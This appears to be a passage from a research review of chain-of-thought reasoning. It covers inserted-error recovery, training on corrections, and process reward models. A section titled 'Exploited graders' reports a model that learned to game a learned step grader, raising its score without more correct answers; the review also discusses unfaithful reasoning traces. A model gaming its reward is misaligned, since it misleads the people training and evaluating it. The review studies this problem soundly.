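GPT-4 nearly always recovered when it could look up the correct number, but on GSM8K, repeating a wrong result led it to answer wrongly in almost three quarters of cases. All three kinds of error are similar in form but differ in how much of the surrounding text supports the wrong number. GPT-4 was more likely to answer wrongly when more of the text supported that number.

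In one example, GPT-4 only partly recovered from a repeated error. In the problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 added $50 to the false $123 and gave Daisy $173. When it added up the three amounts, it used the correct $125 for Samantha without comment, so its total was $398 instead of $400.

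Larger errors were easier to repair. When Yee and colleagues raised a number in GSM8K traces by 1, Llama-3-70B recovered 32% of the time, compared with 79% when they raised it by 101. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also recovered more often from the larger error. A model that did not use the number's value would have recovered equally often from both.

Replacing ten letters at random in the text before an error raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K from 70% to 99%. Yee and colleagues had expected a model to rely less on text that showed signs of carelessness. If they are right, the way a trace is written affects how much a model uses its content.

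The models also differed in whether they acknowledged correcting the error. On GSM8K, when a wrong result was stated once, GPT-4 openly corrected the error or redid the calculation in 52% of its responses and recovered without a clear explanation in 27%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 3% and 66%. Yee and colleagues call the unexplained recoveries unfaithful. These recoveries are stronger evidence than the open corrections that a model can reach an answer without relying on the written step, because nothing in the text replaces the wrong number before the right one appears.

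These experiments also insert calculation errors, which are an unusual kind of mistake. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference and found only seven with a calculation error that spread to later steps. Misreadings and bad plans are more common, and a model may be better or worse at repairing those.

### Early errors and late errors

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that later errors do more damage than earlier ones, even though an early error can affect every step after it. They altered a number in correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and had the model continue. On four-step problems, where the model originally scored 95.75%, accuracy fell by 14.64 points when the error was in the second step, 29.56 points when it was in the third, and 51.69 points when it was in the last.

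The drop roughly halves with each further step the model has left to write, as it would if each of those steps had an even chance of repairing the error. An error in the last step usually changes the answer, so to be correct the model has to give a final answer that differs from the result it has just written.

The exact numbers are doubtful, however. An appendix to the same paper gives drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for numeric errors in the second, third and fourth steps, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. On those figures, the position of a numeric error hardly matters. Position did have a strong effect in the main results when the error was a swapped operator, such as a plus for a minus. On three-step problems, accuracy fell by 18 points when the swap was in the second step and by 57 when it was in the last.

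Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step matters most. They tested two reasoning models, which write long traces before their answers, on AIME problems. They cut each trace where the model turned to an alternative approach and made it answer from the opening part alone. Full traces were on average 40 points less accurate when this early answer was wrong than when it was right. But the researchers inserted no errors in this comparison, and traces that begin badly may belong to harder problems. The gap remained when they grouped problems by difficulty, but the groups were broad, so difficulty could still explain part of it.

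Their second experiment did insert an error. They took the model's own correct write-up of a solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. For the false version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct opening and 28.5% after the false one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

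The two openings differ only in a number, so this is strong evidence that the content of the text affects the answer. But the supposed first step is nearly a complete solution ending in a false result, and such an error would come late in a normal trace. The experiment therefore agrees with the main results of Zhang and colleagues more than its title suggests, since in both cases the false conclusion appears when little seems left to work out.

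How much each model wrote after the false opening may explain part of the difference between them. The 7B model wrote about 1,100 tokens and lost 66 points, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 and lost 34. Two models are too few to establish a pattern. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of questions paired with a faulty first step, on which the accuracy of eight open reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%.

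More steps therefore depend on an early error than on a late one, but the model also has more text in which to find and repair it. Which effect is stronger should depend on the length of the trace, how many later steps use the false result, and how often the model checks its work. In a four-step school problem, for example, a model that rarely checks its work has little chance of correcting a mistake in the last line.

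### Seven ways to disturb a reasoning model

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest experiment of this type in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They divided each model's reasoning trace into paragraphs, made one change at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the trace's length, and deleted everything after it. The same model then continued from that point eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer.

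The table describes the seven changes. Its last three columns show how much longer or shorter the whole trace became for the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and for two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. These numbers exclude the inserted text.

| Change | 1.5B | R1-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +14% | +5% | +8% |
| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | −37% | −35% | −44% |
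| Scatter random characters through one step | +111% | +10% | +6% |
| Replace a step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +159% | +167% |
| Add a wrong step | +32% | +14% | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +66% | +20% | +18% |
| Replace a step with the start of an unrelated trace | +146% | +30% | +35% |

Most models recovered almost completely from most changes, and the larger ones generally did better. On the logic problems, with one wrong step added 30% of the way through the trace, eight of the nine models still scored between 94% and 99.8%, and the smallest scored 63%. When von Recum and colleagues added five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B still scored 99%, while the smallest model fell to 46%.

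The main drawback of recovery was extra text. A wrong step made traces 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote traces five times as long, but it did the same after a correct step by another model, so the error did not cause the extra length. Irrelevant text generally lengthened traces far more than false text did. A model that finds a wrong sum can correct it in a line or two, but if a paragraph about the American Constitution replaces a step, the model no longer has that step to work from.

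On mathematics, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the researchers compared 100 paraphrased traces with the originals by hand to check that they preserved the meaning. This is evidence that form matters in a model's own reasoning, as it did in fine-tuning. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, such as "Wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed traces, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text. When the models continued from that text, they expressed doubt at nearly the same low rate, wrote less, checked less and made more mistakes.

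The comparison is not quite fair, because the paraphrase rewrites everything up to the chosen point, while each of the other changes affects only one step. Paraphrasing a single step might have done no harm. On the science and logic problems, irrelevant text and random characters did more damage than the paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference to their model, but its four-sentence traces probably contained few expressions of doubt for a paraphrase to remove.

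Early changes did somewhat more damage than late ones, the reverse of the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' main results. This is less surprising given the difference between the models. Reasoning models often keep working long after they have found the answer, as Liao and colleagues observed, so the correct result may already appear several times by the 90% point of the trace. These models also commonly check a result before giving it, which gives them a chance to repair even a late error.

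### What recovery implies about content

If a model still reaches the right answer after a false step, its answer did not depend on that step being true. These experiments give thousands of counterexamples to the claim that the whole trace must be valid for the answer to be right. They also support the sceptics' warning that readers can't assume the conclusion depends on every line of a trace.

But recovery is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the content of its trace. In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The experimenters inserted the claim that multiplying any two-digit number by nine gives 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the relation given in the problem. The inserted claim was fluent, relevant and written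 like a mathematical fact, so the model could not have identified it as false from its form.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing wrong steps with correct ones, both written by another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and inserted at the same positions in the same traces. Wrong steps led to more expressions of doubt than correct ones. In eight of the nine models, they also led to longer traces, by an additional 3 to 18 percentage points. Steps written to be wrong may also differ subtly in style, but the most obvious difference between the two conditions is whether the step is true.

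The style of an inserted step apparently helps prompt a model to check it. After a correct step from another model was inserted into its reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried the step on the number 23, and continued. The unfamiliar style may have prompted the check, but the result depended on what the step claimed.

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps by adding "Wait" after each change to the models' reasoning on the logic problems. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of problems on which they were robust by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated trace was inserted 10% of the way through. It added less than one point after wrong steps, where there was little room for improvement because most models already recovered. The word may mainly help a model return to the question after it has drifted to another subject.

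A model can also recover by solving the problem again without using the earlier text. The 1.5B model was robust on 67.1% of the problems when it continued QwQ-32B's traces after a change at 30%, compared with 65.3% when it continued its own. QwQ-32B reached 97.1% when it continued the small model's traces. So the ability of the model that continues matters much more than which model wrote the first 30%. Every original trace had led to the right answer, so the test can't measure the effect of a misguided beginning.

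Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which limits all of these results. A model can repair a false step much more easily when it can already solve the problem. On a problem at the limit of its ability, it may have found the right step only once in many attempts, and it might not detect a false replacement. A model that solved a problem once may also fail on the second try even if nobody changes its trace, which may explain part of the smallest model's low score.

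Recovering from one false step is also very different from working with false steps throughout. In these experiments, the text before the change is usually intact, and the model then writes a long continuation, most of which may be correct. The results are therefore compatible with the poor performance of models trained on fully flawed solutions or swapped traces.

### Earlier mistakes in long tasks

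Sinha and colleagues studied errors that build up over many exchanges by having models keep a running total. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets a word and adds that word's number to the total. It doesn't have to plan or know anything else. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered directly, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

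To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose. Open models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

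Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. If so, false content harms a model in a second way, besides supplying wrong numbers. Because the effect begins only after the first error, it explains why a run is hard to save once it has gone wrong, but not why error-free runs became rare by turn 15.

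Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Past mistakes had less influence because the traces did not refer back to earlier answers and the software removed earlier traces from the conversation. Training may also have contributed, since reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely continuations. Chain-of-thought prompting without such training did not stop past mistakes from lowering accuracy.

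Written steps also helped within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers at once without them, while its reasoning version, R1, could add more than 100. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, addition is not inherently serial, so the failure reflects what these models had learned to do in one pass rather than the limits the theorems describe.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

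If repairing errors is a skill, models could learn it from training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with iGSM, the word-problem generator that Puduppully and colleagues also used. The most common reasoning mistake models make in iGSM is to start on a quantity before they know its inputs. In the manatee problem, a model would make this mistake by defining each manatee's organs before working out its salivary glands.

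Models trained only on correct solutions already carried some information about such mistakes. Using a model's internal activations just after it had named the next quantity, a simple classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity was ready to compute, but it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made. Ye and colleagues used this signal to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence to try again. This improved accuracy, but the method relies on chance to produce a better step.

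Training on corrections worked much better. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into the solutions and followed each one immediately with the correct step. Models trained from scratch on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. Within limits, more errors gave better results, even when about half of the steps had a false start before them. The models seldom wrote false starts at test time. A step can start with many wrong quantities but few right ones, so the correct step probably remained the most likely continuation, as it did when other researchers replaced digits at random.

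Hardly any of these training traces were valid by the strict definition, but models learned more from them than from valid traces. This is good evidence that training traces don't have to be free of errors. It doesn't show that correctness is unimportant, because every mistake came with its correction and the calculation that led to the answer was sound. When Chandra and colleagues mixed in flawed solutions without corrections, accuracy fell.

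The timing of the training also mattered. Models that had first learned from error-free solutions gained little from later fine-tuning on corrections that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Adjusting all the parameters worked but required a lot of data. A trained model needed only a slight adjustment to detect mistakes, so correcting them seems to be a separate skill that is harder to add.

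Ye and colleagues also found an easily made substitute for real mistakes. They took a step from later in the same solution, inserted it too early, and followed it with the correct step. Some of these insertions were harmless because certain steps can be done in any order, but the method worked nearly as well as carefully constructed errors. Most of the inserted steps were wrong only because they needed results that had not been computed yet, so the models probably learned to check whether a step's inputs were available before taking it.

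## Step-by-step grading of reasoning: selection and training

Researchers who insert an error into a solution know where it is, but to study the errors that models make by themselves, they need a way to grade each step. They use these grades for selection and training. In selection, a fixed model writes many solutions and a grader picks the one whose steps it grades highest. If the chosen solutions reach the correct answer unusually often, well-graded steps predict correct answers. In training, the grades serve as rewards that change the model, so only training can show that rewarding correct steps makes a model more accurate.

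### How a step gets its label

A process reward model learns from solutions with labelled steps. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model, which learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right.

People can supply the step labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. All steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect.

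Because annotators are expensive, many researchers estimate the labels instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways of turning the count into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

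Suppose the cafeteria with 23 apples uses 20, buys 6 more, and divides its apples equally among three baskets, so each basket gets 3. The table shows a solution whose second step is false, along with invented counts for eight continuations from each step.

| Step | Annotator's label | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3 | Correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
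| 3 + 6 = 10 | Incorrect | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 10 ÷ 3 = 3⅓ | Incorrect | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

Most continuations recover from the false step, perhaps because the model rechecks the addition when ten apples don't divide evenly among three baskets. The step therefore passes under the hard label, and also under the soft label if the cut-off is one half. The division is correct arithmetic but uses the wrong total, so the annotator rejects it, even though a single recovery is enough to give it a hard label of 1.

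Correct steps can also be mislabeled. If a problem is so hard that continuations from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a hard label of 0. A false step from which the model recovers 20% of the time gets a hard label of 1 in 83% of cases. These labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given step, which depends on whether the step is correct, how hard the remaining work is, and how well the model repairs errors.

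### From step scores to a choice

Once trained, the process reward model gives each step of a new solution a score between 0 and 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. A solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20 gets 0.019, so it ranks below one with three scores of 0.9, which gets 0.73. Multiplication also penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Another common rule uses the lowest step score as the solution's score.

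In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem, a grader scores them, and researchers check the final answer of the highest-scoring one. All the candidates answer the same question, so question difficulty can't confound the result, as it could in simple comparisons between valid and invalid traces. However, the grader may select right answers using signs other than the correctness of the steps.

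### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning included at least one step that annotators judged incorrect.

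Some models were trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer. Others were trained on human solutions, which counts as process supervision because it teaches every step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
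| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome-model rewards | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process-model rewards | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, teaching the steps reduced trace error from 19.8% to 11.4% but reduced final-answer error by only about one percentage point. So on these problems a model could write noticeably worse steps and answer almost as well, which is evidence for the sceptics. But the trace error figures are rough estimates. Annotators checked 200 correct answers per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

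The outcome model did almost as well as the process model at both selection and training. Uesato and colleagues found that this was because the outcome model's scores, surprisingly, agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise faulty steps because they help predict a wrong answer. The comparison was also uneven, since the process model started from the outcome model's parameters and was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions.

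The last two rows show the effect of rewards. In each round, the grader picked the best of 96 candidates, and the language model then trained on the picks. The outcome model chose among whole solutions, while the process model chose among candidates for each next step. Both kinds of reward lowered final-answer error by one or two points, and process rewards had no advantage over outcome rewards.

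### Harder problems and more labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought the result might be different with a stronger model, harder problems and more human feedback. They used a version of GPT-4 to generate solutions to problems from MATH. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly showed annotators "convincing" failures, which had wrong final answers but high scores from the current process model.

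The process model picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat the outcome model and majority voting for every number of candidates, and its lead grew as that number rose. A larger pool is harder in one respect, because it is more likely to include a wrong solution that the grader wrongly scores highly.

The researchers also tested both graders on exams released after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method chose among 100 solutions.

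| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

On the three AP exams, which are for secondary-school students taking college-level courses, the outcome model chose correct answers less often than a majority vote did. It trailed the process model by 9 to 18 points on these exams, but by only 4 on the competition problems, which most resemble MATH. This suggests that the grader learned something more general from step labels than from final-answer labels. The differences for single subjects are uncertain because each question is worth about two points on the smaller exams.

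These results cover only selection, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. They also trained their two large graders on different solutions, so part of the gap could come from the data rather than the type of label.

### What continuation labels teach

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) estimated step labels from continuations instead of relying on annotators. Using the resulting grader's scores as rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the grader to select among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. Selection added more than twice as much as training did on MATH, but slightly less on GSM8K. The training gains are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning, so they combine the benefit of grading steps with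 the benefit of reinforcement learning in general.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, reports that graders trained on continuation labels usually did worse than graders trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. This is because, as in the apple example, models can reach a right answer from wrong steps or a wrong answer from right ones.

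The study also criticises best-of-N selection as a test of process models. Some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and a grader that correctly rejects them scores lower on this test. Tuning graders for selection therefore pushes them towards judging answers. In a significant share of solutions, existing process models gave their lowest score to the final-answer step. A grader that relies mainly on that step is in practice an outcome model, and its success at selection is little evidence of how well it judges the earlier steps.

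ProcessBench directly tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that all the steps are correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores for many graders, including two built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores are F1, which is high only if a grader both catches errors and passes correct solutions.

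| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Annotators (Lightman and colleagues) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Continuation labels were nearly as good on grade-school problems but almost useless on olympiad problems. The two sets of labels cover different solutions, so their source may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the calculation above, in which correct steps in hard problems are often labeled wrong because no continuation succeeds.

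Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, propose a different measure that also needs no annotators. They train a second model to predict the correct answer from the steps so far, and define the gain from step j as

gain = log p(answer | steps up to j) − log p(answer | steps up to j − 1).

One of Ton and colleagues' examples asks for 2(u + v), where u is 12 and v is 13. If the step "u + v = 25" raises the predicted probability of the correct answer, 50, from 0.2 to 0.8, the step's gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. A wrong sum should produce no gain. They report that their measure found failures more accurately than *Math-Shepherd*'s method on arithmetic, GSM8K and the steps annotated for Lightman and colleagues.

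The measure tracks usefulness more closely than validity. A correct restatement of the question has no gain, while a sum that is always one too high would still let the second model work out the answer. The theory rules out the second case by assuming that nothing after a failed step gives more information about the answer.

### A grader that learns from verdicts

Fan and colleagues trained graders to find faulty steps without any step labels. The grader reads a solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards it only when the verdict is right. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the average ProcessBench score of one version of Qwen3-4B from 60.3 to 85.2. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen process model, trained on labels from continuations and a stronger model,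 scored 78.3.

The grader improved substantially only when it wrote out its chain of thought. Another version of Qwen3-4B improved by 13.9 points from a starting score of 63.8 with a chain of thought, but by only 0.7 points from 47.5 when it had to give the labels and the verdict immediately.

Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality. The left side is the amount of information in the written thoughts about which steps are correct, beyond what the grader already had after reading the solution:

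information about the steps ≥ uncertainty before writing − uncertainty from wrong verdicts − uncertainty that the step labels would leave.

The first term on the right is the grader's uncertainty about the verdict before it writes anything. The second depends on how often its verdicts are wrong, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the correct label of every step. If these terms are 0.9 bits, 0.47 bits (from a 10% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If the grader can guess the verdict from a quick reading, the first term is small and the bound no longer requires the thoughts to contain any information about the steps.

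The bound doesn't guarantee that the grader will label steps correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to. Its verdicts soon improved, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong. The method also helped less with records of AI agents using tools, where a task can fail because of an action the agent never took.

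Selection provides the most informative result for the larger dispute. Another model wrote eight solutions to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting chose the correct answer 67.8% of the time, the untrained Qwen3-4B 72.8%, and the trained version 73.3%. A perfect grader would have reached 78.1%. Training improved the model's ability to find faulty steps by 25 points, but its ability to choose answers by only half a point. A grader that can solve the problem itself may only need to compare each answer with its own, so success at selection is weaker evidence about steps than it seems.

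### When final answers cannot locate a faulty step

Learning from final answers works only if a faulty step changes how often the answer is right. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how quickly that effect fades as more steps follow.

In a simple model, a solution is always either on track or off track, and each new step has a 10% chance of switching it. A switch back on track is a repair. If one solution is on track after a certain step and another is off track, their chances of being on track one step later are 90% and 10%. Every further step multiplies this 80-point difference by 0.8. After ten steps the chances are about 55% and 45%, and after twenty they are 50.6% and 49.4%. Detecting so small a difference from final answers alone would take thousands of solutions.

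Emadi's theorem covers more general cases. It measures how far two probability distributions differ by their chi-squared divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Let Δ² be the divergence between the sound and the faulty case just after the step in question, and let η be the largest share of it that can survive one more step. In the simple case, η is 0.8², or 0.64. If k steps remain, at most η^k Δ² is left at the end. To tell the two cases apart with a total error of at most ε, the number of final answers n must satisfy

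n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k Δ²).

With fifty steps remaining and Δ² = ε = 0.1, the minimum is about 1,600 answers if η is 0.9 and about 450 million if η is 0.7. Solving for k gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n answers can be enough. With a million answers, the critical horizon is roughly 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of answers at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

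Sampling many continuations from one point has limited benefit because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, even a very large number of continuations provides no more information than 1/ρ independent ones.

The signal fades because later steps repair old errors and introduce new ones. If the chance of switching in the simple case were 1% instead of 10%, the horizon for a million answers would grow from about 26 steps to about 285. Recovering from mistakes makes long traces reliable, but it also makes the mistakes harder to find from final answers alone. The false sum in the apple example is hard to find for this reason, since five of the eight continuations recovered from it.

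The theorem applies to a learner whose only evidence about a step is the final answer. A pretrained grader can already recognize that 3 + 6 is not 10, which may be how Fan and colleagues' graders learned to locate errors from verdicts alone. Emadi also notes a contrary theorem from 2025, in which Jia and colleagues prove that outcome and process supervision need similar amounts of data, up to a polynomial factor, if the training attempts adequately cover the situations that other strategies would lead to. In Emadi's setting, the data needed for such coverage grows exponentially with the number of steps.

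### Rewarding steps during training

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with several mixtures of process and outcome rewards. Their process reward was the share of written steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for very long traces. They also checked whether the traces for 45 of the test questions were logically sound.

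| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| Half of each | 57.4% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Process rewards alone gave accuracy ten points higher than outcome rewards alone. But they also gave the lowest share of valid traces, although Palandye and colleagues claim in their abstract that these rewards improved the validity of steps. The reward counts matching calculations but doesn't check how they connect, so a model can earn it with a rambling trace that contains the right numbers. The researchers found that these traces were often too long and repeated steps.

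The result therefore supports process rewards without showing that valid traces caused the gain. The process reward also uses more information than the outcome reward, because it draws on the reference solutions. The last calculation in these solutions normally produces the answer, so the process reward includes much of the outcome reward. Each condition was trained only once, and 22% and 40% of 45 questions are only 10 and 18 traces. The mixture with 90% process reward is more encouraging for the view that validity and accuracy go together, since it was nearly as accurate and had the most valid traces.

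*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses process rewards only where outcome rewards provide no guidance. It builds on GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the reward. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no reward on 46% of the MATH training problems.

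For these problems, VeriGate uses a process reward model. It adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares the sum with the group average to get the step's credit. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give sums of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is higher for a step that leads to further good steps, but if all scores are positive, it is also higher for early steps and long solutions. When at least one solution is right and at least one is wrong, VeriGate uses only the usual outcome reward.

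The table averages accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, standard GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Outcome only, improved GRPO | 26.6% | – |
| Process scores combined into one reward, no outcome reward | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step credits, no outcome reward | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

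VeriGate beat standard GRPO by 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these figures average relative gains, so small benchmarks can dominate them. For the 7B model, one more correct answer on the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% improvement. VeriGate beat the improved form of GRPO by 1.2 points for the small model.

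### Exploited graders

The small model did much worse when trained on process scores without an outcome reward. With the product of the step scores as its only reward, it reached 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for standard GRPO. During training on hard problems, the process score rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. In one example, the trained model wrote numbered steps that began with a long restatement of the problem and led to a wrong answer. The larger model lost only about one point on average under the same reward, so the damage depends on the model as well as on the grader.

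A second grading model confirmed that the small model had learned to exploit the one used in training. On a 0-to-1 scale, the training grader gave the small model's solutions an average of 0.51, while *Math-Shepherd*'s process model gave them 0.03. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Agrawal and colleagues regard VeriGate's higher score from the independent grader as a sign of better reasoning, but it did not come with more correct answers, as both models got fewer than 2% right in this test.

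VeriGate's comparison within the group offers some protection, because a habit that raises every step's credit by the same amount doesn't change any step's credit relative to the group average, so training doesn't reinforce it. But a habit that adds the same amount to every step score raises the credits of early steps more, because those credits include more scores. A habit that appears in only some solutions can also raise their credits relative to the rest.

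The best-known objection to process rewards comes from DeepSeek, which tried them while developing DeepSeek-R1 and dropped them. Its 2025 paper on the model gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, automatic labels were not good enough and human labeling could not keep up, and the model being trained can exploit a learned grader, which also has to be retrained. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished solutions. Its decision is evidence against using learned graders to provide rewards in large-scale training, given the extra computation, but it does not show that correct steps are useless.

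Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a learned score is a proxy for the real goal, and that it becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Comparing a final answer with the known answer provides such evidence. VeriGate keeps that comparison wherever the comparison can distinguish between solutions, which may be why it avoided the collapse.

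### Denser feedback or correct feedback?

Process supervision also gives a learner more feedback, which might explain its benefits even if the correctness of the steps mattered little. For example, the reward used by Palandye and colleagues gives partial credit to attempts that an outcome reward would treat as equal failures, so the model has more to learn from. The low share of valid traces is consistent with partial credit producing most of the benefit.

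Lightman and colleagues came close to separating the two explanations in selection. They trained three series of small graders on the same solutions but with different labels. The first series learned whether each solution's final answer was right. The second learned a single label per solution from the large process model, which can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The third learned the large model's labels for individual steps.

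The graders trained on the large model's verdicts were noticeably better at choosing solutions than those trained on final answers. Both received one label per solution, so the amount of feedback cannot explain the difference. The verdicts probably helped because they took the reasoning into account. Graders trained on step labels chose better still. Lightman and colleagues used these labels only up to the first mistake, so for a fully correct solution they contain the same information as a single verdict. For a faulty solution, they add information about correctness by showing where the first mistake is.

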